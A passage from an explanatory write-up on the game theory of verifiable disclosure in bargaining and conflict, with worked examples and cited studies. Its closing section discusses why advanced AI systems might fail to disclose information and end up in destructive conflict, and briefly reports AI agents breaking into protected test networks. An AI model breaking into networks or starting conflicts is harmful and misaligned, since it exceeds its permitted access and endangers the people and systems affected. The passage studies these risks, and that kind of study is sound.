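- If B takes silence to mean 0.4, A stays silent. B's estimate is then correct, because the silent A's have strengths of 0.3 and 0.5.

Both are stable, so the same cost can lead to full or partial disclosure. Above a cost of 0.2, full disclosure is impossible, because an A with strength 0.5 would rather pass for the weakest type than pay to disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves the general result that full disclosure is possible exactly when no type does worse by paying to disclose than by being mistaken for the worst type.

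Running a simple test uses few resources compared with a serious conflict. A may lose far more through the information it reveals, for example when it proves that it knows a flaw in B's software.

### Gains from hiding strength

A may also want B to underestimate it. A weak army may want to pass for a strong one to deter an attack, while a strong army may want to pass for a weak one to lure its enemy into attacking. If B takes silence to mean weakness, the strong army stays silent, and if B takes it to mean strength, the weak one does. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full unravelling if no types want to pass for one another in a cycle like this.

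Rivals in a costly contest may also choose not to disclose facts they could prove. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton take from earlier work, two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, much as both sides in an arms race pay for their weapons. Each firm could prove how much it values the prize, on a scale from 0 to 1, but in one equilibrium neither does. A firm that values the prize at $s$ bids $s^2/2$. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.6, the firms bid 0.32 and 0.18, spending a total of 0.5 on a prize worth 0.8 to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher value could bid almost nothing and the other could stay out.

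Withholding one fact can also keep others hidden. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) describes a firm that won't disclose a secret technology. Other private information stays hidden as a result, and the outcome is inefficient.

### An opponent with only a few options

In the basic example, every small rise in B's estimate of A's strength helps A. This may not hold if B has only a few possible responses, such as attacking or backing down. Suppose B backs down whenever it expects A's strength to be at least 0.6. If A would prove only "at least 0.5" whether its strength is 0.5 or 0.7, B estimates the strength at 0.6 and backs down in both cases. An A with strength 0.7 gains nothing by proving more, so B never learns which of the two it faces.

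*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies this effect with a seller who can prove the quality of a product. Quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer will buy a bundle with an add-on only if the expected quality is at least 0.75. If the seller earns nothing from selling the product alone, it can sell the bundle half the time by proving only that the quality is at least 0.5, which raises the expected quality to 0.75. With full disclosure, it would sell the bundle only a quarter of the time. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and the best one for the buyer, so the ability to prove everything doesn't determine how much the seller discloses.

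### An opponent who uses the proof to demand more

A has a different reason to keep quiet about its walk-away point. Ali and colleagues describe a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a final price. If the buyer proves the exact value, the seller will charge that amount.

Suppose A's walk-away point is 30, 50 or 70, with equal probability, and that it equals what A expects from a fight. Fighting destroys 25, so B expects 75 minus A's walk-away point. B makes one final offer, and without any proof its choices look like this:

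| B offers | Who accepts | B gets on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Only 30 | 33.3 |
| 50 | 30 and 50 | 35 |
| 70 | All three | 30 |

B offers 50, so an A with a walk-away point of 70 fights. If every A had to prove its exact walk-away point, none would fight, but an A with a walk-away point of 30 would get 30 instead of 50.

The outcome is better here when A can prove only lower bounds. An A with a walk-away point of 70 proves "at least 70" and gets 70. The other two types stay silent, and B's best offer to them is still 50, because that earns it 50 on average while an offer of 30 would earn 47.5. Nobody fights, no type of A does worse than before, and B's average rises from 35 to 43.3. *Voluntary Disclosure in Bilateral Transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, where an informed trader who faces a counterpart with market power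 chooses to disclose just enough for every worthwhile trade to take place.

As in the war example, an A with a walk-away point of 70 is indifferent between proving it and fighting, because it gets 70 either way. Ali and colleagues also find that such games have a wide range of equilibria, including full disclosure, partial disclosure and silence. In their insurance example, some of these leave the customer worse off than if disclosure were impossible. They note that such worries led the US Congress in 2008 to bar health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. Similarly, being able to prove its walk-away point might leave A worse off if B comes to expect the proof.

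When both sides have secrets, they may do better to disclose in small steps. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, study rivals so opposed that whenever one learns the truth, the other loses. Even they can exchange information in equilibrium, because each discloses a little in the hope that the other will reciprocate, or to learn from the other's reaction. Lower bounds suit this gradual disclosure because A can prove "at least 0.3", wait for a similar proof from B, and only then prove "at least 0.5".

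### Why advanced AI systems might still not disclose

More capable AI systems might overcome some of these obstacles, for example by building successors that are easier to inspect. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives three reasons why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level, might still fail to disclose information that would prevent conflict.

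- **Pressure of time.** Designing a more transparent successor may be slow and difficult, and a system that spends its effort on this could fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- **Abilities that arrive in the wrong order.** Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings.
- **Limits of computation.** A system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the only way to find it out is to run expensive simulations. It may also be hard to check that an opponent has disclosed its real private information.

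The first reason depends mostly on how fast the competition is, and a bargainer could reduce the pressure by preparing its proofs before a dispute begins. The second already looks plausible, because AI agents have broken into well-protected test networks, while no one can yet prove much about how a large model will behave across all prompts. The third resembles the problem of universal claims that have no short certificate, and better engineering may not remove it.

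In theory, agents that can disclose conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available. Clifton therefore concludes that agents that don't disclose conditionally must be unable to. This assumes that agents settle on the efficient equilibrium, which Clifton considers likely but not certain. Two sides can still end up fighting if they commit to incompatible demands without knowing each other's commitments.

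Partial progress could make conflict worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead actors to make threats more often and increase overall losses, and reports that some internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this. Proofs of ability seem less dangerous in this way than proofs of resolve, because A can make its agent more stubborn by changing one number but can't make it stronger that way.
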